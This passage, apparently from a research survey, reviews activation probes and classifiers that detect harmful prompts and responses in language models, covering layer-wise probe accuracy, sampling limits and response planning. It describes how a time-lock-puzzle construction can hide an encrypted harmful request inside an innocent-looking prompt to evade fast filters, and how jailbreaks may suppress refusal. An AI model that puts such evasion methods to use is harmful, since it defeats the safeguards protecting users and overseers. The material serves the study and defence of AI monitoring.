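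In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how easily a probe can read labels from activations. They counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A complicated rule, or one that takes many examples to learn, makes the message longer. They tested the method on real parts of speech and on a control task that gave each word an arbitrary label. At the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because it could memorise which label belonged to which word. But the arbitrary labels took 267 kilobits to send, and the real ones only 163. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also recommends comparing probes against a randomised control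 instead of relying on their loss alone.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied to Pimentel and colleagues in *Conditional probing*. They accepted the mathematics but denied that researchers use probes to estimate mutual information. They argued that a probe estimates usable information, and that the choice of probe is a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores a property. They also found that usable information can fall with depth. In ELMo, a linear probe got 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech from the first layer above the word embeddings than from the embeddings themselves, but only 0.16 bits more from the second layer.

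Pimentel and Cotterell later revised their original argument, which assumed unlimited data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead measures what a learner can extract from a given number of labelled examples. By this measure, processing can add information. With very few examples, a large activation can be worse than none, because the learner overfits to chance patterns in it. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches the usable information of Xu and colleagues.

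Hewitt and colleagues have the better account of what probes measure, but the practical advice of Pimentel and colleagues is sound for a safeguard, since an operator has no reason to mind if a probe learned to recognise harm by itself. The operator should use whichever detector catches the most harm with the available computing time and labelled data. These limits define the class V that matters and affect how to interpret claims about where in a network a property appears. If a linear probe fails at layer 10 and succeeds at layer 14, the property has become more accessible in between. *Where meaning lives* (2026) cautions that differences between layers in its own linear probe results indicate accessibility, not the presence or absence of information.

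### Two early detectors that save nothing

With unlimited computing power, a detector could use an earlier layer's activations to detect anything that a final-layer probe could. In a 32-layer model, for example, a detector at layer 16 can contain a copy of layers 17 to 32 and the unembedding matrix. It runs the layer-16 activations at all positions through this copy and gets exactly the probabilities that the model is about to compute. However, this takes extra computing power and delivers the result no sooner than the model does.

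A common shortcut is to skip the remaining layers and multiply the layer-16 activation by the unembedding matrix. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that this effectively assumes the remaining layers add nothing. The shortcut takes almost no compute, but it is wrong wherever those layers matter.

Useful detectors lie between these extremes. In the drug example, the next layer might contain millions of weights, but a detector needs to reproduce only the two hidden units that compute the product. Using a probe at a middle layer assumes that most of the remaining computation is unrelated to harm, or that a small network can approximate the part that is related.

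An operator can technically detect harm before the user sees the first word by having the model generate the whole response in a hidden trial and giving it to a judge. If the operator then generates the visible response with the same random draws, it will be identical to the trial, so the verdict will apply to it exactly. However, the trial takes about 500 forward passes for a 500-token response. Since the checked response is then ready to send, there is no point in generating it again, and the method amounts to holding the response back until it is complete.

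A trial run with fresh random draws shows only one of the responses the model might write. If a prompt leads to a harmful response one time in ten, a single trial has a 90% chance of missing it. The operator would need 22 trials to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. At 500 tokens per trial, that takes about 11,000 forward passes.

### When no fast filter exists

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under an assumption from cryptography, that for some models no detector can find a shortcut, however clever it is. Their first theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt and run much faster than the model. They consider this the natural case, because an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

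The theorem states that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a second source, which produces harmful prompts, and a model that follows them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. "Much faster" means that if the model needs about t steps per token, the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. The theorem does not rule out a filter that takes half as long as the model.

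The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a long series of steps, even with many computers working in parallel. The classic version starts with a number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With n = 55, a starting number of 2 and t = 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 36, 31 and so on, reaching 16 after ten squarings. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but someone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. That remainder is 24, and 2^24 gives the same answer. The saving is trivial here but enormous when t is in the billions. For large n, no comparable shortcut is known without the primes, though nobody has proved that none exists. A large quantum computer could break this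 version, and cryptographers have proposed others that may resist one.

In the construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent prompt, but replaces the random draws that choose its words with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Because both look random, the result reads like any other innocent prompt. The target model recovers the draws from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't detect that the prompt hides a request.

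Another theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the response. For any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's responses are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The harm is again locked in a puzzle, but this one is solved only in the outside world, when someone acts on the response. The theorem has some bearing on the claim that a detector can contain a judge, because here no efficient judge exists. Ball and colleagues compare such a response to a complex business plan whose harmful consequences are hard to foresee from the text.

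These theorems show what could exist, but they don't show that any deployed model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have turned out to be real before. A flaw in contracts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum seemed purely theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show how often ordinary harmful prompts get past fast filters.

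The theorems also do not count against activation monitors in general, because they concern filters that have no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires such access. In their first construction, the model decrypts the harmful request before carrying it out, so a monitor with access to the model's internal state at that point could read the decrypted request.

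A monitor that read the model's state before most of the computation was done would not have this advantage. Suppose a probe could recognise the harmful prompts from the state after a few steps, long before the model had solved the puzzle. A filter could then run those steps itself and apply the probe, which would make it the kind of fast filter that the theorem rules out. Ball and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their proof, because the model in their first theorem has no secret key and its only advantage over the filter is more time to compute.

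### Why time is harder than depth

The gap between present and readable information may be much wider in time than in depth, though this is an inference and not a published theorem. Ball and colleagues define a language model as any algorithm that gives probabilities for the next token, with no limit on the number of steps it takes per token. A real transformer has a fixed number of layers. A detector at layer 16 of 32 may miss something that a final-layer probe would catch, but only 16 more layers of computation are needed to produce the final-layer activation, whatever the prompt.

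In a 32-layer model, a probe on the last token of the prompt reads the result of at most 32 layers of sequential computation. A response isn't limited to 32 layers, because each forward pass needs the token from the one before. A 500-token response takes 500 × 32 = 16,000 layers in sequence, and a model that reasons at length before it answers may use many times more. By writing down intermediate results and continuing from them, the model can carry out a calculation far too long for a single pass.

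A model might work through a long business plan, find only near the end that the cheapest option involves deceiving customers, and recommend that option. If the operator always takes the most probable token, the prompt fully determines this recommendation, so the mutual information between the prompt's activations and the harm is as high as it can be. But there may be no way to predict the recommendation much faster than by working through the plan. In that case, every probe on the prompt will fail unless it can guess from something correlated with the outcome.

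Many harmful responses can be forecast without solving a long problem first, such as when someone asks for instructions to build a bomb and the model begins to comply. Some facts about the rest of a response are also easy to read in advance. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of a response remained. On a set of maths problems, probes on single layers in the upper third of Qwen3-4B were wrong by about 80 tokens on average. The number of remaining tokens depends on every pass still to come, yet a linear probe can read a rough estimate of it from the model's current activations.

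## At which layers harm can be read

Researchers look for the layer at which harm becomes readable by training the same kind of probe separately at every layer and comparing the scores. Most of these experiments use prompts rather than responses. A simple probe usually works well long before the final layer, but results differ on how early, and on whether harm becomes harder to read again in the last few layers.

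### One probe per layer

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a visual tool for studying how jailbreaks work, reports the steepest improvement with depth. The researchers trained linear probes on 3,600 examples from a version of the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench that includes jailbreak attacks, and tested them on another 400. Accuracy rose from a low of 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. They conclude that early layers capture only limited meaning. Their description of the probes doesn't name the model or explain whether "harmful" refers to the prompt or the outcome of the attack.

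Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found almost no rise in probe accuracy with depth. They split harm into 55 subcategories, such as employment scams, data theft and weapons, and trained a linear probe for each one at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes on the residual stream had a mean accuracy of about 0.89. Accuracy dipped at layer 1 and was at least 0.84 at every other layer.

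Each of these probes was trained on only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. The researchers combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, then tested them on new data, made up of 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.60, when calling everything safe would have scored 0.50. The first test had shown little difference between layers, but on this one some did better than others, and the best five were 9, 11, 12, 14 and 15.

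The broadest comparison is by Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, and covers 12 models with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with three versions of each: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" one, whose weights someone has edited to stop it refusing. The simplest probe in the study takes the largest value of each number in the activation over all the tokens of the prompt, which gives one vector x per prompt. It then finds the direction from the average harmless vector to the average harmful one, and scores each new prompt by how far its vector extends in that direction:

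w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

score = w · x

Llorente-Saguer computed the averages from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions in Alpaca. In three of the four families, AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. In Qwen2.5, which has 24 layers, it was below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 and recovered to about 0.97 at layer 22. A second probe ignored the activation's length and measured only its angle to a reference direction, and its AUROC stayed above 0.95 throughout. So the middle layers of Qwen2.5 held the information, but the first kind of probe could not use it.

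Results like these can come from accidental differences between datasets. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before running the experiments, but a random direction still had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model. This suggests that the two groups of prompts may also differ in ways unrelated to harm, such as length.

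### Why the last layer may not be the best

Harm can be hard to read from the final-layer activation, even though that activation has to determine the next token. Two texts with identical next-token probabilities normally have identical final-layer activations, apart from overall size, even if only one of the texts is harmful.

Suppose a recipe for custard and a recipe for a poison both contain "heat the mixture to 80 degrees". The next token in both is probably "Celsius" or a comma. The more closely the two sets of log-probabilities agree, the harder it is for a final-layer probe to tell the recipes apart at that position. Lower layers don't have this constraint. The model uses their keys and values to compute later tokens, so training can favour lower-layer activations that carry information about what the recipe is for.

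This makes a loss of readability possible, but not certain. The word "nutmeg" might have a chance of one in ten thousand in the custard recipe and one in ten billion in the other. This difference hardly affects the text, but it amounts to 13.8 in log-probability, which the final-layer activations must reflect and a probe might detect. Position also matters. At the last token of a prompt, the next token is the first of the response, and if the model was trained to refuse, that token may begin an apology. The final layer could then be an excellent place to detect a request that the model is about to refuse.

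Some results fit the idea that late layers encode the exact next token at the expense of information about harm. On new data, Shah and colleagues' residual-stream probes did best between layers 9 and 15. Their probes on attention outputs missed more HarmBench prompts in the first and last layers than in the layers between. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that misbehave widely after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Its probes for harmful behaviour had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95, which peaked around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly in the last layers.

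Other results count against it. The probes in *NeuroBreak* performed best in later layers, and in Qwen2.5, probing layer 22 of 24 worked far better than probing the middle. Khatri and colleagues' final-layer probe scored 83% on BeaverTails, and it got an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, two other safety datasets. They probed only the final layer, so their results don't show whether another layer would have been better. They also conclude that the information is linearly separable, but this doesn't follow, because their probe had 12.6 million parameters, far more than a linear probe would have.

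None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A direct test would compare how well final-layer probes perform at positions where harmful and harmless texts have similar next-token probabilities and at positions where those probabilities differ. Without such a test, the explanation is a reason to compare the last layer with earlier ones before choosing or rejecting it.

### Retraining the top of the model

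The most practical evidence about late layers comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic's 2025 work on monitors that need little compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They tested the detectors on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that outside testers had used to get harmful responses from a model. The harmless test prompts included many borderline cases.

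In early experiments, linear probes continued to perform well up to the final layer, so the researchers tried retraining only the top of the model. They added a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and trained a copy of the last layer to answer "harmful" or "not".

They also tried three linear probes. One averages the activations over the whole prompt. Another reads the last token after the added question. The third scores every token and keeps a moving average,

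EMA(t) = 0.5 × s(t) + 0.5 × EMA(t−1),

where s(t) is the score at token t, and reports the highest value that the average reaches. This helps with long prompts. If 20 consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 0.9 and the others score 0.05, the plain average of the scores is only 0.067, but the moving average rises to almost 0.9.

For comparison, they trained four smaller language models as separate classifiers. They measured performance with log-space AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

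| Detector | Extra computation (% of the main model's) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1 | Worse than the smallest classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About level with the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 | Rises with size |

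The compute figures are approximate, and those for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. If the upper layers had made harm much harder to read, a classifier that branched off 16 layers from the top should have done better than one that branched off just below the last layer. But this is a slightly unfair test of the explanation about late layers, because the added question makes the next token the verdict on the prompt. A layer that represents more about the next token therefore also represents more about the verdict.

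The detectors that use little computation also worked well as the first stage of a two-stage system. If the two stages use C₁ and C₂ computation per prompt, and the first stage passes on a fraction f of harmless prompts, then the average computation per harmless prompt is C₁ + f × C₂. Suppose the moving-average probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the main model. The average is then 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's computation, instead of 100% if the classifier read every prompt. In the experiments, two-stage systems reduced computation more than tenfold without losing much performance.

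These detectors judged only the prompt, so the results don't show how well late layers predict or recognise a harmful response. No one attacked the detectors directly, either. The testers' prompts came from attacks on Claude 3.5 models with different safeguards, whereas the probes read Claude 3 Sonnet models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes may be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

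### Reading what a layer adds

These layer comparisons leave open which part of a layer a probe should read. Most probes read the residual stream, which is a running sum. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compares such probes with ones that read only the attention outputs or only the feed-forward outputs.

On conversations about biological weapons, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points of log-space AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 points in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward outputs were best, by 3.6 points. On chemical weapons, the feed-forward outputs were best in all three models, beating the residual stream by 12 points in Llama, 10.9 in Gemma and 6.6 in Qwen. Shah and colleagues found a smaller advantage of the same kind. On new data, accuracy was 0.65 for attention outputs and 0.60 for the residual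 stream.

The probes of He and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one long vector, so they don't show which depth is best. But they do show that a linear probe can make poor use of information in its input. A linear probe given the residual stream at every layer can subtract one layer from the next to get the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs. It can't separate the two, although a large enough network could recompute them. Since the residual stream contains the same information as the separate outputs, the better results for separate outputs must come from the form of that information or from how easy it is to train on.

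### Topic, request and response

A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may be detecting a dangerous topic, a harmful request or a harmful response that the model is about to give. These often occur together in test data, but they can also occur separately.

| Example | Dangerous topic | Harmful request | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital asks how a ransomware attack spread, and the model explains | Yes | No | No |
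| Someone asks for working ransomware, and the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone hides the same request in a jailbreak, and the model complies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone asks for a business plan, and the model recommends cheating customers | No | No | Yes |

A probe that recognises only the topic would wrongly flag the hospital and miss the business plan. Shah and colleagues give examples of probes reacting to single words. The word "weapon" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's "cooking weapons", and "threat" scored 0.85 in a forecast of thunderstorms.

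He and colleagues found the same problem in probes that score conversations token by token. A few technical terms could push the score of a harmless discussion over the threshold. They changed the training so that the score depends on the average over the eight most suspicious 16-token stretches, and penalised isolated spikes in harmless conversations. This raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36% relative to the earlier method, but the probes still did worse on long professional discussions full of technical vocabulary.

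*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested the difference between topic and request with matched pairs. In each pair, one request asks for something harmful, such as deploying malware, and the other asks for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. Schwarz used Llorente-Saguer's method to train probes on AdvBench and Alpaca for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

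The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test that compared AdvBench requests with harmless XSTest prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. Schwarz had set the probes' thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests. At those thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, even though XSTest is meant to be a hard test for false alarms.

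In 83% to 93% of pairs, the probes scored the harmful request higher than its legitimate partner. But scores varied so much from one pair to another that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates (missed harmful requests and flagged legitimate ones) was between 23% and 33%. Other probes trained on the same data made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

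Better training data removed most of the difficulty. Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, using activations from layer 12 or 14 of three models with 28 or 32 layers, and they had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen. Another method, trained on a separate collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on any matched pairs. So activations around the middle of these models do separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, at least in these data, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had not learned to use that difference.

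The activations may not have been needed. A classifier trained only on word frequencies from the same matched pairs reached 0.955, and adding the activations did not measurably improve it. The models that wrote the pairs may have used certain words more often in the harmful versions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also provides only partial evidence that probes detect more than words, because much of their advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts.

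An experiment with ciphers gives stronger evidence that probes can detect meaning. He and colleagues enciphered harmful and harmless text in five ways, for example by swapping neighbouring letters. Llama-3.1-8B could not read the ciphers, and a probe trained on plain text had an AUROC of only about 0.60 on them. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the same probe reached about 0.99 without retraining. The cipher text had not changed, so the improvement must have come from how the model processed it. This also supports the idea that activation monitors can catch encoded requests that a text classifier can't read.

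Recognising a harmful request is still different from predicting a harmful response. Llorente-Saguer's abliterated models had been edited to remove the mechanism for refusing, yet their AUROC for harmful requests was within 0.003 of that of the ordinary instruction-tuned models. The same request can therefore score high in both kinds of model, even though one refuses it and the other answers in full.

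Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. According to Llorente-Saguer's summary, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters encoded the two at different token positions, and steering along each direction affected behaviour differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extended this work to GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before answering. Its harmfulness and refusal directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.16 between them.

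*HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. It suggests that some jailbreaks may suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If so, a probe for harmful requests could catch a jailbreak that a probe for refusal would miss, but it would also flag the requests the model was going to refuse anyway. Predicting the response itself requires a probe trained on what the model goes on to write.

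### When a high AUROC hides low recall

Llorente-Saguer also tested several published safety classifiers on the same prompts as the probes. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and XSTest.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B text classifier) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B text classifier) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Best linear probe, average over 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
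| Latent Guard (activation probe) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B text classifier) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma has an AUROC of 0.94 but misses about 70% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test had 750 harmless prompts. If eight of them scored above every harmful prompt, AUROC would fall by only 0.011, but recall at this false-positive rate would be zero. Small differences in AUROC between layers are therefore a weak basis for choosing where to put a probe, and in the three of Llorente-Saguer's families with flat profiles, recall may vary more between layers than AUROC does.

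The same gap appears when developers change a model. A probe trained on the base version of Gemma-3 had an AUROC of 0.92 on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version. At a 1% false-positive rate, the first probe had a recall of 18% and the second had 75%. In the other three families, AUROC fell by at most 0.01, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also found little loss across four families.

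In many of the models tested, then, harm can be read early, but this is an empirical finding that the final-layer argument doesn't imply. The argument applies equally to Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, although the same simple probe fails in most of Qwen2.5's layers and works in almost all of Llama-3.2's. It would also apply to a model in which no simple probe worked at any layer. An operator who wants to use a middle-layer probe therefore has to test it on the specific model, and again after each round of training.

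## How much of a response is settled before the first word

A probe that reads only the prompt's activations can at best estimate how likely a harmful response is, even if it was trained on what the model goes on to write, because the response depends on random sampling that hasn't happened yet.

For a prompt x and fixed sampling settings, such as the temperature, this probability is

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) × harm(y),

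where the sum runs over every possible response y, and harm(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. If p(x) is 0 or 1, the prompt settles the matter before the first word. If p(x) is 0.5, nothing in the network at that point distinguishes the runs that will turn out harmful from the ones that won't.

### The best possible forecast

Suppose a service receives only two prompts, equally often. Prompt A gets a harmful response in 30% of runs and prompt B in 1%. In 100 runs of each, the model writes 31 harmful responses and 169 harmless ones.

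Before the first draw, a detector can't distinguish one run of prompt A from another. If it flags them all, it catches 30 of the 31 harmful responses (97%) but also flags 70 of the 169 harmless ones (41%). To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, it could flag only about 2.4% of prompt A's runs, chosen at random, and its recall would fall to about 2%. The best possible AUROC is 0.78.

Before the first word is sampled, the best a detector can do is rank prompts by p(x), the probability that a response to prompt x will be harmful, and flag those with the highest p first. Flagging every response to a prompt catches harmful and harmless responses in the ratio p to 1 − p. Low recall may therefore be due to the randomness of sampling rather than a bad probe. Researchers could find out which by sampling many responses to each prompt, estimating p and calculating the best achievable score.

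### When a false alarm costs little

The importance of this limit depends on whether the 70 harmless responses to prompt A are refusals or useful answers. If they are all refusals, the user loses almost nothing when they are blocked, having been refused anyway. The service can then refuse prompt A every time, stopping 97% of the harmful responses without losing any useful answers. The false-positive rate of 41% is correct but irrelevant to this decision. An operator in this position should label prompts by their estimated risk and count only blocked useful answers as false alarms.

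If the 70 harmless responses are good answers to a legitimate question, blocking them does real damage. It would then be better to let the model start writing and watch what it does.

Another reason to judge the prompt and not the single response is that someone determined to get the harmful answer can ask again. The chance of at least one harmful response in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After ten tries, this is 97% for prompt A and 10% for prompt B. After a hundred tries, it reaches 63% for prompt B.

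### How often refusals change between runs

Larsen measured how often this happens in *The Instability of Safety* (2025). He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times per model: at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random draws) at each. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. With the temperature fixed at 1 and only the seed changing, 13% to 24% did.

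Some of these changes are between a refusal and a cautious partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 25% to 11%. The judge also sometimes labeled identical responses differently. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

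Temperature 0 did not make the models fully repeatable either. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text in all five runs for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the models. So in practice, removing the random draws doesn't quite make p(x) equal to 0 or 1.

Most of the requests were still close to settled. At temperature 1, on average 93% to 96% of a request's runs shared its most common label. But the requests that models complied with more often were less stable, so forecasts are least certain for the requests where they are most needed. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers in 20 runs. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. All four models are small by current standards,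 so these figures may not apply to the models that companies deploy.

A probe can forecast refusal well and still run into the sampling limit. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the last prompt token to predict whether a model would refuse if it always took the most probable token. In seven models, the AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996. They then sampled ten responses from each model, at temperature 2, to every prompt it had refused. For 14.5% to 38% of these prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and didn't refuse. Temperature 2 is unusually high, however, and a response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless.

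The near-perfect AUROC is also weaker evidence of forecasting than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests in one test, and 87 of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Predicting such a refusal is close to predicting the next token, which the final-layer activation has to encode anyway. A high AUROC on these refusals therefore doesn't show that the activation can predict harm that appears 300 words into a response.

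### Whether models prepare later words

A probe could forecast distant harm more easily if the model worked out later parts of its response in advance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, argue that models do. They trained small networks on prompt activations to predict six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
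- which animal a story would introduce
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The main experiments used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, and the other predictions beat random guessing. Performance dropped but remained above chance when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another. Within a model family, larger models' responses were easier to predict.

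A response can be predictable without being planned, although Dong and colleagues call this planning. A hard exam question makes a wrong answer likely, and a story that opens at sea will probably introduce a fish or a gull. A classifier that read only the prompt's text could use the same clues, so predicting the response better than chance doesn't show that the model has planned it. Dong and colleagues took their labels from the most probable response to each prompt, which avoids the sampling limit. They leave open whether the information they found influences what the model writes.

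Experiments on rhyme address that last question by changing the activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can finish a couplet. The model can improvise, picking a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it can plan, picking the word earlier and writing towards it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku (described in Jacopin, *Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026). They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the next line with "rabbit". Features (activation patterns that researchers associate with a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the ending changed, but only if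 they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a new word there made the model end the line with it 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Later work on open models has produced mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that steering Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy for ordinary rhyming. When unsteered models continued from the words that steered models had written before the rhyme, they usually went back to the original rhyme, so those words had done little to prepare for the new one.

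Jacopin found almost no effect at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In his most direct test, he replaced the line break's activations at every layer with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies rather than a refutation, since his models were far smaller.

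The small models may still have had the information needed to predict the rhyme, because the end of the first line was in the context and later tokens could attend to it directly. A model that can attend to "grab it" when it produces the rhyme doesn't have to store one at the line break. For the same reason, a detector may be able to predict something that the model hasn't prepared.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes activations that a probe can use to predict the coming rhyme from activations that affect the rhyme. A monitor only needs activations to be predictive. The larger difficulty in applying this work to safety is that a harmful passage may come hundreds of tokens into a response that could have gone another way, while a rhyme comes a few words after the line break and the poem's form requires it.

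### Recognising the request before the response

Some probes that seem to predict harmful responses actually detect harmful requests. The probe in *Learning to Stay Safe* is meant to predict harmful responses and has an AUROC above 0.9, but its labels come from the prompts. The harmful examples are requests from a safety dataset, and the harmless ones are mostly ordinary instructions and maths problems. The labels don't depend on what the model wrote in reply, so this is not strictly pre-generation detection.

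The difference is large for a model that usually refuses. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama-3.1-8B model in the same paper gave a harmful response to only one of 300 harmful requests (0.33%). A perfect detector of harmful requests would flag all 300, and 299 of those flags would be wrong as forecasts of a harmful response. The paper uses the probe to decide how tightly to hold a model to its original behaviour during fine-tuning. The probe suits that purpose because a harmful training example is worth guarding against whether or not the original model would have refused it.

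A probe that detects harmful prompts can be poor at predicting which prompts a model will refuse. Howard and colleagues compared methods for predicting refusals, including TPC, an activation probe that flags harmful prompts. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with benign ones, TPC flagged 61% to 77% of the prompts that the models would have answered. The researchers' own method, which combines their refusal probe with a check of the first few words, flagged at most 2% of them. Some of that advantage comes from the check on the words, but a detector trained on the model's own refusals is still the better starting point for predicting them.

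*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a small experiment that separates concern about a request from the decision to refuse it. The experiment used a method that puts a medical model's internal states into words while the model reads and writes. Concern about safety appeared during reading in 11 of 14 unsafe requests that the model went on to refuse, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Language about refusing appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but during writing in all of them. In another six unsafe requests, the same concern appeared and the model then complied. A monitor that detected this concern would have flagged those six in the same way as the 11 refused ones.

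### ForeSight and the first response token

Once the software has drawn the first token w, the probability of harm changes from p(x) to p(x, w). The old probability is the average of the new ones:

p(x) = Σ P(w | x) × p(x, w).

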